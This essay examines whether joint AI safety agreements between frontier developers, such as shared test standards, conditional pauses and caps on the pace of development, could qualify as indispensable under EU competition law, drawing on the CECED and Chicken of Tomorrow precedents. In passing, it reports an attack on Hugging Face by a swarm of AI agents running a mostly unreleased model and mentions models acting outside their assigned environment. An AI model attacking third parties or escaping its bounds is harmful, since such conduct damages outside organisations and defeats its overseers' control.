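# Are joint AI safety commitments indispensable under EU competition law? Competitive races and the first-mover disadvantage

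## Which agreements between AI developers are at issue, and why must they be shown to be necessary?

EU competition law forbids rival companies from agreeing to compete less with one another. It makes an exception for agreements that bring a real benefit and restrict competition no more than that benefit requires. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, may soon want to rely on this exception. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. The current proposals depend on the companies acting together, and some such agreements would clearly restrict competition. To keep them lawful in the EU, the developers would have to show, among other things, that the restriction is indispensable,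 meaning that no milder, practicable arrangement would bring the same safety benefit.

### The prohibition and the exception

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between businesses that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An informal understanding is enough, and so is a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly coordinate without quite reaching an agreement. The Treaty's examples include a particularly relevant one, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine each participant up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

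An agreement can restrict competition by "object or effect", and an authority has to prove more in the second case. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature, as price fixing between competitors is, that the authority need not show its effects. For any other agreement, the authority has to show that it harms competition compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the agreement.

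Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, but EU competition law can still apply to their agreements. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), a case about foreign producers whom the Commission accused of coordinating their prices to European customers, the Court of Justice held that jurisdiction depends on where firms implement an agreement, not where they make it. In *Intel* (2017), the Court also accepted that the Commission may act where conduct abroad will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to European customers, so an agreement made in San Francisco to hold back a model would delay those customers' access too.

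Article 101(3) contains the exception. It has four conditions, and an agreement must meet them all:

- The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable to that benefit.
- The agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

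Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on the subject, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it, and the firms that invoke the exception must then prove all four conditions. The regulation also abolished the system under which firms notified an agreement to the Commission and waited for an exemption. Since 2004 firms have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and they find out whether they were right only if an authority or a claimant challenges it. So developers would need evidence that their agreement is necessary before they signed it. They could also lose on that point alone. An agreement might prevent a catastrophe and still fail the test if each developer would have taken the same precaution anyway or if a statute already required it.

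### The proposal that made the question practical

The idea of a joint slowdown predates September 2026. In June, Felstead (2026) discussed a suggestion from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, that developers might pause together under verification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* is the paper in which he warned that antitrust law (the American name for competition law) might prevent this. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

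On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in his view progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the July attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

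By pacing he means that companies would keep developing models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He concedes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and nobody could have learned much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argues that with current models, an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Because delay alone improves nothing, a pacing agreement would have to rely on that claim to meet the first condition of Article 101(3).

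The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of independent evaluators continuing access to its premises and systems, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this alone.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
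3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Article 101 bears on the coordination between developers. Embedded evaluators need no contact between rivals, as the American law firm Holland & Knight points out in its analysis of the plan, and treaties between states are not agreements between businesses. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, he specified government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes this as a request for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety measures without risking accusations of collusion.

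He addressed that request to Washington. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noted that the essay never mentions Europe. The omission matters because an American waiver would remove liability under American law but not under Article 101.

In his essay, Amodei argued that companies should work out standards together while regulation proceeds, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Some had already started. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and said that they needed no waiver to do so, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now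 a Sherman Act lawsuit*, together report. Within a week of the essay, four American consumers had sued the three companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Four model agreements

The word "coordination" is too vague for a legal test. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an early legal study of the problem, sorted cooperation between AI developers into fourteen forms. Four model agreements, listed here from mildest to most severe, are enough to cover the range of proposals in 2026. The sample clauses are illustrations that no developer has proposed.

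An **information exchange** obliges developers only to report incidents, threats and safety findings to one another. A clause might read: "Each party shall notify the others within 72 hours of any incident in which its model acted outside its assigned environment, and shall describe the technical cause." Every developer still decides alone what to build and when to sell it. The reports might harm competition, however, if they reveal more than safety information. Rivals can learn from a detailed account of a failure that a competitor's next model will be late, and they may then compete less hard.

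Under a **common test standard**, developers adopt the same minimum tests and safeguards before release but stay free to do more. A clause might read: "No party shall release a model before independent evaluators have tested its capacity to assist with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the party has put the listed safeguards in place." Developers can then no longer compete by testing less than the minimum to reach the market sooner. The standard also raises costs, which burden small developers more than large ones. Developers still compete on safety above the minimum, and on everything else.

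A **conditional pause** goes further by restricting development itself. The developers agree to stop training or release above a stated capability until someone has verified the agreed safeguards: "A party whose model succeeds in more than half of the agreed autonomous hacking tasks shall stop training it, and shall not release it, until the evaluators confirm that the safeguards work." Holland & Knight read Amodei's plan as allowing for such checkpoints, where a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would need certificates before further development or deployment. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, includes a version in which a single auditor examines several developers' models, and all the developers must pause if any one model fails. A developer whose own model had passed would then lose time because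 of a rival's failure, which is a far heavier restriction than a duty to stop one's own dangerous model.

Under a **pace cap**, developers agree to limit training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), the frequency of releases or the speed of capability gains. The clause can be as short as "No party shall release more than one new frontier model in any period of twelve months." Amodei's essay comes closest to this where he writes of limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight write that such limits could cover training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

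The pace cap restricts competition most. Developers compete mainly on how capable their models are and how soon customers can have them, and the cap fixes both by agreement. It also applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Under a conditional pause, a developer with better safeguards can resume sooner and so still gains from being good at safety, whereas a cap makes it wait as long as its most careless rival. The cap also fits the Treaty's wording, because it literally limits "production" and "technical development". An authority would have a strong case for treating it as a restriction by object.

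American lawyers reach a similar ranking. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a study of how antitrust law bears on joint safety research, puts output restrictions first among its specific concerns. Holland & Knight observe that a court would see a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. They warn that if an American court classes an agreement as a naked restriction of output, no safety justification is likely to save it. EU law, by contrast, does not exclude any type of agreement from Article 101(3) in advance. Developers who had agreed on a pace cap could still try to prove the four conditions, however poor their chances, which is why it matters so much in Europe whether the restriction is indispensable.

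There appears to be no EU decision yet on a safety agreement between AI developers, so Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues from general principles. He separates cooperation on safety from coordination designed to limit output or protect incumbents, and thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not impede market entry or expansion. The suspicion that such cooperation would protect incumbents is widespread. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* contends that pacing would give a massive advantage to large, established companies, including Anthropic. Incumbents seeking protection from newcomers would give much the same public reasons as developers who sincerely feared a disaster, and good faith is not one of the four conditions. The parties have to show that the restriction achieves something that no milder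 measure could.

### Three rival answers

Whether they could show it is in dispute, and support for each of the three possible answers can be found in Amodei's own writing.

One argument is that a binding agreement is necessary because a developer that slows down alone falls behind and may lose customers to rivals that carry on, so each waits for the others. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his further argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If so, unenforceable promises are insufficient, though this is at least as good an argument for a statute as for a contract.

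Others would say that each developer can act alone. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. InfoCom reports that it has since delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and improve its alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one developer's practices can spread to others. Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and those companies then take much more interest in it. Amodei calls such effects very strong. The stronger they are, the less an agreement adds. But he also insists that commercial competition drives a very real race to the bottom. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before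 using a more capable model to improve future ones, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days. The shorter wait might reflect fear of falling behind, which would suggest a limit to acting alone, but it might equally reflect the ordinary caution of a first trial.

The remaining answer is that regulation suffices. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei himself called rules for all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because they also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. His November essay sets out principles for such legislation. Part of it already exists in Europe. Constantin points out that since August 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents.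 A developer cannot call an agreement indispensable if it only repeats those duties. However, Huijts finds that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased research model.

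## What must be proved to show that an agreement is indispensable?

To choose between these three answers, a competition authority or a court would have to apply the indispensability condition. The European Commission has published two documents explaining how it applies this condition. Its *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) cover restrictive agreements of every kind; Article 81(3) is now Article 101(3). Its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), usually called the Horizontal Guidelines, cover cooperation between competitors. Chapter 9 applies the same condition to sustainability agreements, in which competitors pursue environmental or social aims. Neither document binds national courts, and the Court of Justice may interpret the Treaty differently.

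### The agreement as a whole, then each restriction in it

Competition lawyers call the benefits of an agreement "efficiencies", which include better products and innovation as well as lower costs. Under paragraph 73 of the 2004 guidelines, firms must show that both the agreement as such and each individual restriction in it are reasonably necessary to achieve the efficiencies. For the European Commission, the decisive factor is whether the firms can achieve more with the agreement or restriction than they probably could without it. They need not prove that the benefits would be impossible without their agreement, so the test is a good deal less strict than the word "indispensable" suggests.

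The agreement as a whole is indispensable only if there is no other economically practicable and less restrictive means of achieving the benefit. The Commission considers whether the firms could have used a less restrictive type of agreement or succeeded on their own, and how long that would have taken. Firms can ignore purely theoretical alternatives, and the Commission intervenes only where it is reasonably clear that a realistic and attainable one exists. The firms then have to explain why that alternative would be significantly less efficient. This leniency would be of limited help to AI developers, because some alternatives to a joint commitment are no longer hypothetical. Anthropic, for example, has unilaterally undertaken to admit embedded evaluators.

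A restriction may bring a real benefit that does not justify it, as one of the European Commission's hypothetical examples shows. A soft-drinks producer with 40 per cent of the market has five-year exclusive purchasing agreements with customers who account for a quarter of demand. It offers customers who account for a further 15 per cent rebates for reaching individual targets. These arrangements help it predict demand and spend less on storage. The Commission considers the restrictions very unlikely to be indispensable, because the producer could make demand predictable in less restrictive ways, such as by offering discounts for firm advance orders.

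If the agreement as a whole passes, the firms have to justify each restriction, both its nature and its intensity. A restriction is indispensable if the benefit would disappear, shrink significantly or become significantly less likely without it. One contract can therefore contain both a lawful restriction and an unlawful one, even if the firms justify both by the same benefit. In another of the Commission's examples, a pizza maker appoints a wholesaler as its only distributor in one country, which cuts distribution costs by 30 per cent. To protect the wholesaler, the contract bars the pizza maker's distributors in other countries from seeking out customers in the wholesaler's territory and from supplying customers there who approach them unasked. The ban on seeking out customers is probably indispensable, since the wholesaler would have less reason to advertise the pizzas if others could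 exploit its efforts, but the ban on filling unsolicited orders probably is not.

A conditional pause between AI developers would have to be broken down in the same way. The sample clause in the previous section bans further training as well as release. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model, which suggests that the danger does not come only from customers misusing the model. If it did, a ban on release would be enough, and the ban on training would not be indispensable. The developers would still have to explain why the threshold is half the hacking tasks rather than three quarters, and why the pause lasts until the evaluators are satisfied rather than for a fixed number of weeks.

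The firms could not defend the clause by saying that one of them had refused to sign without it. The European Commission states in paragraph 74 that the question is not whether the firms would have concluded the agreement without the restriction. A developer might insist on a pace cap as a condition of joining a common test standard, but that would not make the cap any more necessary to safety.

The test is also stricter for more severe restrictions. Those the Commission classes as "hardcore", such as price fixing and limits on output, are unlikely to pass. A pace cap would therefore need much better evidence than an information exchange, even if both were meant to produce the same benefit.

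Some restrictions are indispensable only for a certain period, and the exception covers them only for that period. More generally, the exception lasts only as long as the facts satisfy all four conditions. Developers might show one year that nobody has adequate safeguards for a certain capability, then lose the exception the next year because somebody has developed them.

### Why the Commission looks at necessity before fairness to consumers

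The Treaty lists the condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit before indispensability, but the Commission puts indispensability first in both sets of guidelines. Its reason is that the fair-share condition involves weighing the agreement's benefits to consumers against its harms, and this weighing should not include restrictions that are already prohibited because they are not indispensable.

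Suppose that developers agree to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to release no more than one model a year. The testing is worth 100 to their customers and costs them 20 through delay and higher prices. The limit on releases costs customers another 50 and adds nothing to safety. The package leaves customers 30 better off, so an authority that weighed it as a whole would allow the useless limit. If the limit cost customers 90, the package would leave them 10 worse off, and the authority would reject the useful testing too. An authority that starts with indispensability avoids both mistakes, because it strikes out the limit and weighs only the testing, which leaves customers 80 better off. Under the 2004 guidelines, the rest of an agreement can stand if the prohibited part is severable from it.

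Because of this order, AI developers could not ask an authority to accept a restriction that contributes little to avoiding a catastrophe just because avoiding one would be enormously valuable.

### The presumption that each firm decides for itself

The Horizontal Guidelines start from the principle that each firm should decide for itself how to make its products more sustainable. If customers value the improvement, firms that choose well will win business from those that don't. So where there is demand for sustainable products, the European Commission considers that cooperation is generally not indispensable.

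Applied to AI, this presumption would rule out many joint safety commitments. A bank that buys access to a model does not want it to leak confidential data or delete files, and can switch to a more reliable supplier if it does. Developers therefore already have a commercial reason to prevent such failures, and would struggle to show that they need an agreement to do it. The bank gains much less from a safeguard that stops another customer from getting help with a biological weapon. It has little reason to pay for that safeguard because the benefit goes mostly to people outside the transaction. Developers would therefore have to separate the kinds of safety their customers pay for from those they do not, a distinction that the word "safety" tends to obscure.

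However, the European Commission accepts in a footnote that an agreement may be indispensable even when consumers are willing to pay for a sustainable product, for instance because firms need to reach a scale at which costs fall. It describes several situations in which firms may overcome the presumption.

An agreement may be indispensable because it reaches the goal faster or at lower cost, so firms can concede that each would eventually have reached it alone. This argument fits an agreement to exchange incident reports, which may well help developers find and repair a weakness sooner. It fits a pause or pace cap less well, because that delays the dangerous capability without by itself bringing any safeguard forward. An authority might accept such a delay as a form of "quicker", but the Commission's wording does not obviously cover it, and the developers would have to show that research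 would in fact catch up in that time.

Customers may also misjudge the benefit. The European Commission gives the example of manufacturers that use oversized packaging because shoppers assume a bigger box contains more. Shoppers would lose nothing if the same contents came in a smaller box, but they may think they are getting less. AI customers could make a similar mistake, because they notice when a model arrives three months late or refuses a request but not when an accident is avoided. This would need evidence, however. In its discussion of consumer benefits, the Commission warns firms not to project their own preferences onto consumers, and developers who sincerely fear a disaster would be especially likely to do that.

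Another justification is that firms may need to cooperate to cover the fixed costs of setting up, running and monitoring a label or standard. The European Commission compares each firm's size with the smallest output at which costs per unit stop falling. The smaller the firm relative to that output, the more plausible its need for partners. A small developer might be unable to afford its own laboratory for testing whether models can assist with biological weapons, but OpenAI and Google would find it difficult to claim the same. The cost of the laboratory would justify sharing it, but the developers would need another reason for agreeing not to release models.

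Finally, a restriction may be necessary to align the parties' incentives. Under paragraph 80, the Commission considers the agreement's economic risks and what each party could gain by not cooperating fully. Its example is a supplier that invests heavily in equipment for one customer. The customer can then demand better terms, because the supplier has no other use for the equipment, and an obligation to buy a minimum quantity may be needed to prevent this. An AI developer that gave outside evaluators access to its systems before its rivals did would run a comparable risk, because it would have borne the expense and exposed its secrets while the others could still change their minds. That might justify a binding duty on all of them to admit evaluators, but it would not justify a limit on what they build. The Commission adds that a common minimum standard, which leaves each firm free to do more,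 is generally sufficient. This favours the common test standard over the two more severe model agreements.

The Horizontal Guidelines also allow for agreements that go beyond what existing regulation requires and for agreements that overcome a first-mover disadvantage. AI developers rely most on the first-mover argument, but they would have to prove that the safety benefit would be lost or much reduced without the agreement. It would not be enough to show that acting alone is unfair because a careful company bears costs that careless rivals avoid. In paragraph 47, the European Commission rejects any claim that firms need a restrictive agreement to ensure fair conditions of competition, because it regards that kind of fairness as a task for the legislator.

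### The washing-machine agreement

In the best-known agreement to pass the test, members of CECED, the European association of household-appliance manufacturers, agreed to stop making and importing the washing machines that used the most electricity. The participants included Electrolux, Bosch-Siemens, Whirlpool and Miele. CECED notified the Commission of the agreement in 1997. In *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of its decision, the European Commission exempted the agreement until its planned expiry at the end of 2001. The Commission later used a similar hypothetical case as Example 5 in its Horizontal Guidelines. The two cases are easy to confuse because their facts are so alike, but their figures differ.

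| | CECED agreement | Example 5 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Market coverage | about 90%, later 95% | almost 100% |
| Energy classes to disappear | D to G, with some exceptions | F to H |
| Their share of sales | 10–11% | about 35% |
| Extra cost per machine | EUR 6.30 to 60 in production | EUR 40 to 70 at least in price |
| Time for buyers to recover it | 9 to 40 months | one to two years for the average buyer, four at most for nearly all |
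| Milder measures rejected | industry-wide target, information campaigns, eco-label | advertising campaign, sustainability label |

In the CECED case, the European Commission found that the phase-out of inefficient machines had the object of restricting competition. Manufacturers had previously competed across the whole range of energy classes. The agreement guaranteed those already concentrating on efficient machines that their rivals would not undercut them with inefficient ones. The Commission still exempted the agreement, so a restriction by object can be exempted in practice as well as in theory.

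The agreement's main benefit was speed. At the 1978 to 1994 rate of progress, the industry would have needed eight years to make machines 20 per cent more efficient, and the Commission expected the agreement to achieve this in four. The Commission then examined three milder ways of reducing electricity consumption.

- An **industry-wide target** would have let each manufacturer choose its own mix of machines, provided that the industry reached the agreed average. The Commission feared that large retailers would use their bargaining power to concentrate their orders on the less efficient machines. A manufacturer could resist by ceasing to make them, but that would amount to applying the minimum standard anyway. An additional agreement with retailers would have been costlier to negotiate and monitor, and possibly more restrictive.
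- **Information campaigns** would have added little to the energy label that every machine already carried. Buyers could see how much electricity a machine used. They still did not take into account the pollution that their purchase would cause for others, and more information would not change that.
- The EU **eco-label** rewards the best products on the market, whereas the agreement was meant to remove the worst. A manufacturer could win the label for its best machines and go on selling inefficient ones.

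The Commission identified why each alternative would fall short, rather than assuming that a binding rule works better than a voluntary one. In Example 5 the manufacturers have even stronger evidence, because they have already tried one of the alternatives. Their advertising campaigns for efficient machines fail, and studies show that this is because many buyers find it difficult to weigh future savings on electricity and water against a higher price today. The Commission concludes that neither collective advertising nor a label could have achieved the same result.

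The Commission was also less demanding in the CECED case than the word "indispensable" suggests. It exempted the agreement even though it acknowledged that pollution from electricity could be reduced more effectively at the power stations, and it did not list a statutory minimum standard among the three alternatives. AI developers could cite this to argue that they need not prove their agreement is the best conceivable policy. They could not safely rely on it where legislation already exists, because the Commission now treats existing legal duties as a reason to deny indispensability in its Horizontal Guidelines.

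The decision is a limited precedent for AI. It is a single Commission decision, more than 25 years old, on an agreement that left about 90 per cent of sales untouched. Manufacturers replaced the withdrawn machines with better ones and continued to compete on price, brand and technical features. A common test standard for AI models would be similar, since it would exclude only the worst models. A pace cap would be different because it would hold back the best models and put nothing in their place.

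The washing-machine manufacturers also had an official scale of energy efficiency, in kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry, and could calculate how soon buyers would recover the extra cost. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. Nobody can yet calculate in this way how much a given safeguard reduces the probability of an AI disaster, so it is much harder to show that a milder safeguard would reduce it significantly less.

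### Two tests that look similar

Indispensability matters only if an agreement restricts competition under Article 101(1). Two other doctrines can keep an agreement outside Article 101(1). Both involve a kind of necessity, so they are easily confused with indispensability, the third condition of Article 101(3).

The doctrine of ancillary restraints applies when firms cooperate in a way that does not restrict competition, but need a restrictive clause to make the cooperation work. A franchise chain, for example, may oblige its shops to protect the chain's uniformity and reputation. If such a clause is directly related to the main operation, necessary for it and proportionate, it falls outside the prohibition in Article 101(1), and nobody has to weigh its benefits against its harms. In 2004 the European Commission required only that the main operation be "difficult or impossible" without the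 clause. The Court of Justice took a stricter view in *MasterCard* (C-382/12 P, 2014), a case about the fees a shop's bank pays the customer's bank on card payments. It held that a restriction is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it. If the operation would merely be more difficult or less profitable, the firms have to rely on Article 101(3).

A clause can therefore fail as an ancillary restraint and still be indispensable. If several AI developers set up a joint testing laboratory, they might be unable to run it without a rule that nobody may use another participant's confidential results to improve its own products. That rule could be ancillary. They could run the laboratory without a ban on releasing untested models. The ban might make the laboratory far more useful, but that argument belongs under Article 101(3). A pace cap on its own could never be ancillary,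 because it would have no main operation to support.

Under the other doctrine, a restriction can escape the prohibition in Article 101(1) if it is inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a Dutch bar rule preventing lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants did not infringe the prohibition. The rule restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied similar reasoning to the anti-doping rules under which two long-distance swimmers had received bans.

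This would appeal to AI developers, who could argue that they were protecting the public from catastrophe without having to show that customers in the relevant market received a fair share of the benefit. But the Court narrowed the doctrine in *European Superleague* (C-333/21, 2023), a case about rules requiring new football competitions to get prior approval from FIFA and UEFA. The Court held that the reasoning of *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* does not apply to restrictions by object, which can be justified only under Article 101(3).

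That almost certainly excludes the pace cap. A conditional pause would be at risk too, depending on whether an authority saw it as a safety measure or as a limit on output. A common test standard has the best chance of not being a restriction by object, but it is doubtful whether even that could benefit from *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. Those cases involved bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, which is rather different from a contract between companies about their own products. Developers would be unwise to sign an agreement assuming they could avoid Article 101(3).

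### What AI developers would have to prove

AI developers would need evidence on each of the following points.

- The benefit is real, and they can say how large it is and when it will arrive. The European Commission rejects unsubstantiated claims. Where nobody can quantify a benefit to society as a whole, the European Commission may accept other evidence of a clear positive effect on consumers, and it attaches particular value to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations.
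- The agreement would bring the benefit about directly. The Commission generally disregards indirect effects, such as higher profits that firms might then spend on research. A pause that merely gave developers time for safety work would be open to the same objection, unless the agreement also obliged them to do the work.
- Each developer would do significantly less on its own. Internal plans, release schedules and records of what the company did under pressure would matter more here than public statements, which are easy to make in support of an agreement.
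- The law does not already require the same measures of each of them.
- Milder arrangements would work significantly less well. The most persuasive evidence would be the results of having tried one, like the failed advertising campaigns in Example 5.
- Enough developers would take part for the benefit to materialise, even if some stayed outside.
- Each clause is no stricter than it needs to be. This includes the threshold that triggers it, the models it covers and whether it applies to training, internal use or release.
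- The restriction will end when it is no longer necessary. The CECED agreement had an expiry date. A pause would need one as well, or at least a stated condition for ending it that the developers could actually meet.

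## When has the disadvantage of moving first justified an agreement between rivals?

A firm has a first-mover disadvantage if it would lose by adopting a costly improvement while its rivals do not. AI developers would probably build their case on this argument, but competition authorities have so far heard it in areas such as chicken production and carbon storage. How well the argument works depends on whether the disadvantage comes from free-riding, an externality or a race. People often confuse the three because in each case a firm can truthfully say that it would act if its rivals did too.

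### Three reasons not to go first

Free-riding means benefiting from another firm's investment without paying for it. Suppose a detergent maker could spend EUR 10 million teaching shoppers that a concentrated powder washes as well as a bulky one, and the new demand would bring in EUR 16 million. If a rival copies the powder and takes half of that demand, the pioneer loses EUR 2 million while the rival earns EUR 8 million without funding the campaign, so both wait. If they split the cost of the campaign, each gains EUR 3 million. The agreement can end once shoppers know the product, because neither firm then needs to fund a campaign that the other could exploit.

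An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a cleaner powder costs 50 cents more per packet and spares people downstream 80 cents' worth of pollution, but shoppers value that benefit at only 10 cents. A firm that switches alone has to charge 50 cents more for something its customers value at 10, so it loses them even though no rival has copied it. An agreement by all suppliers to drop the dirty powder would work, but it would have to last, because future shoppers will be no more willing to pay to reduce pollution that affects other people.

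Suppose two firms are racing to develop the same product, and the first to finish will win most of the market. If only one of them spends six extra months on testing, it loses most of the market to the other, even if customers value the testing and the other firm copies nothing. An agreement that both will spend the six months keeps either firm from falling behind, which a shared advertising budget or a better-informed public would not do.

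### What the Commission's guidelines cover

In its Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission uses the term "first mover disadvantage" for free-riding. It accepts that an agreement may be necessary to stop rivals from free-riding on a firm's investment in promoting a sustainable product and informing consumers about it. A footnote gives the example of a company that pays to market a new sustainable product, after which competitors sell their own versions to the customers it has won over. The Commission adds that the agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase", which makes sense for free-riding because a product needs to be launched only once.

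The guidelines treat externalities separately. The Commission recognises that market forces may fail to deliver a benefit because the people who gain from it are not the ones who buy the product. If consumers will not pay more for a product made with a clean but costly technology, an agreement to phase out the polluting technology may be necessary. The Commission also calls it free-riding when some washing-machine producers keep selling polluting models after others have stopped. But this is an externality problem too, because those producers are serving customers who do not want to pay for cleaner air, not exploiting anyone's advertising.

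The Commission does not mention races when it discusses indispensability. It comes closest when discussing restrictions by object, where it condemns sustainability standards that disguise a limit on innovation and, drawing on the *Car Emissions* case, agreements to develop technology no further than the law requires. In ordinary competition law, a slower firm is supposed to lose its lead. A developer that defends an agreement by citing its fear of losing a race is therefore asking for relief from the competitive pressure that the prohibition exists to protect.

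Developers could still invoke the first-mover disadvantage, because the Commission gives the launch of a sustainable product only as an example of a market failure and says there may be others. But an argument by analogy is riskier than one the Commission has already accepted, and the decided cases give limited support to the analogy.

### Chicken of Tomorrow

The best-known test of the argument comes from the Netherlands. In February 2013, Dutch poultry producers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on minimum welfare standards for chicken, under the name "Chicken of Tomorrow". All chicken meat in Dutch supermarkets was to meet them by 2020. The birds would belong to a slower-growing breed, live for 45 days instead of 40, and be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also get more straw and at least six hours of unbroken darkness a day. The agreement did not cover prices.

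The supermarkets would also have stopped selling regular chicken. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) concluded that this went too far in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, published in January 2015. Supermarkets sell 95 per cent of the chicken meat Dutch consumers buy, so anyone who wanted the cheaper kind would have had few other places to buy it.

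ACM tried to measure whether shoppers would gain. It asked about 1,600 people to choose between hypothetical packs of chicken that differed in price and in how the birds had lived, and used their choices to calculate what each improvement was worth to them. *Valuing Sustainability* (van der Veer, 2015) reports that shoppers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilo for all the improvements together, mostly for the sake of the animals. ACM put the extra cost at EUR 1.46 per kilo and assumed that producers would pass all of it on. The average shopper would then have been 64 cents worse off per kilo.

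That alone was enough to rule out the agreement, but ACM also doubted that it was indispensable. The supermarkets argued that none of them wanted to be the first to switch to more expensive chicken, for fear of losing customers. ACM replied that they had been selling more sustainable chicken for years. Its chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said he did not believe they needed a joint arrangement to take regular chicken off the shelves. He added that better information could still achieve a great deal.

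Van der Veer, an economist at the consultancy RBB Economics, found that reply unconvincing. Organic and free-range chicken appealed to a minority of shoppers who cared more about quality than price. Most of the chicken sold was the cheapest kind, on which supermarkets competed fiercely, and a chain that replaced only its cheapest chicken with a more expensive kind might well have lost many customers. He was right that success in a niche does not prove that a firm can change its main product alone. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it treated one cautious model for hospitals as evidence that equal caution would be commercially viable in everything a developer sells.

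### What the supermarkets did without an agreement

Five years later, ACM's Dutch-language memorandum *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) compared the abandoned plan with the chicken then on sale.

| | Birds per square metre | Lifespan in days |
|---|---|---|
| Regular chicken before the plan | 21 | 40 |
| Chicken of Tomorrow | 19 | 45 |
| Coop, Spar, Hoogvliet and Jan Linders, 2020 | 17 | 45 |
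| Albert Heijn's own standard, 2020 | 15–16 | 49 |
| Jumbo's own standard, 2020 | 13.5 | 49 |
| Better Life label, one star | 12 | 56 |

With a few exceptions and gaps in the data, the supermarkets had met or exceeded the planned standard. All the chains replaced regular chicken during 2016 and 2017, and by 2018, two years before the agreement's deadline, almost all their fresh chicken came from slower-growing breeds. Chicken with an organic label or the Better Life label, which an animal-welfare charity runs, rose from 11 per cent of the market in 2014 to 21 per cent in 2018, then fell to 19 per cent in 2019. Martijn Snoep, ACM's new chairman, concluded in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that the supermarkets had been perfectly able to switch of their own accord.

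In 2019 a kilo of chicken fillet with one Better Life star cost on average EUR 2.36 more than fillet without a label. Some shoppers were paying a larger premium than the EUR 1.46 that ACM had thought too high for the Chicken of Tomorrow, but they were getting a larger improvement. The agreement would have fixed one unambitious standard for everybody, whereas competition produced several, the lowest of which was generally at least as good. However, only about a fifth of the chicken sold carried such a label, so the premium reflects what keener shoppers would pay, not what the average shopper would.

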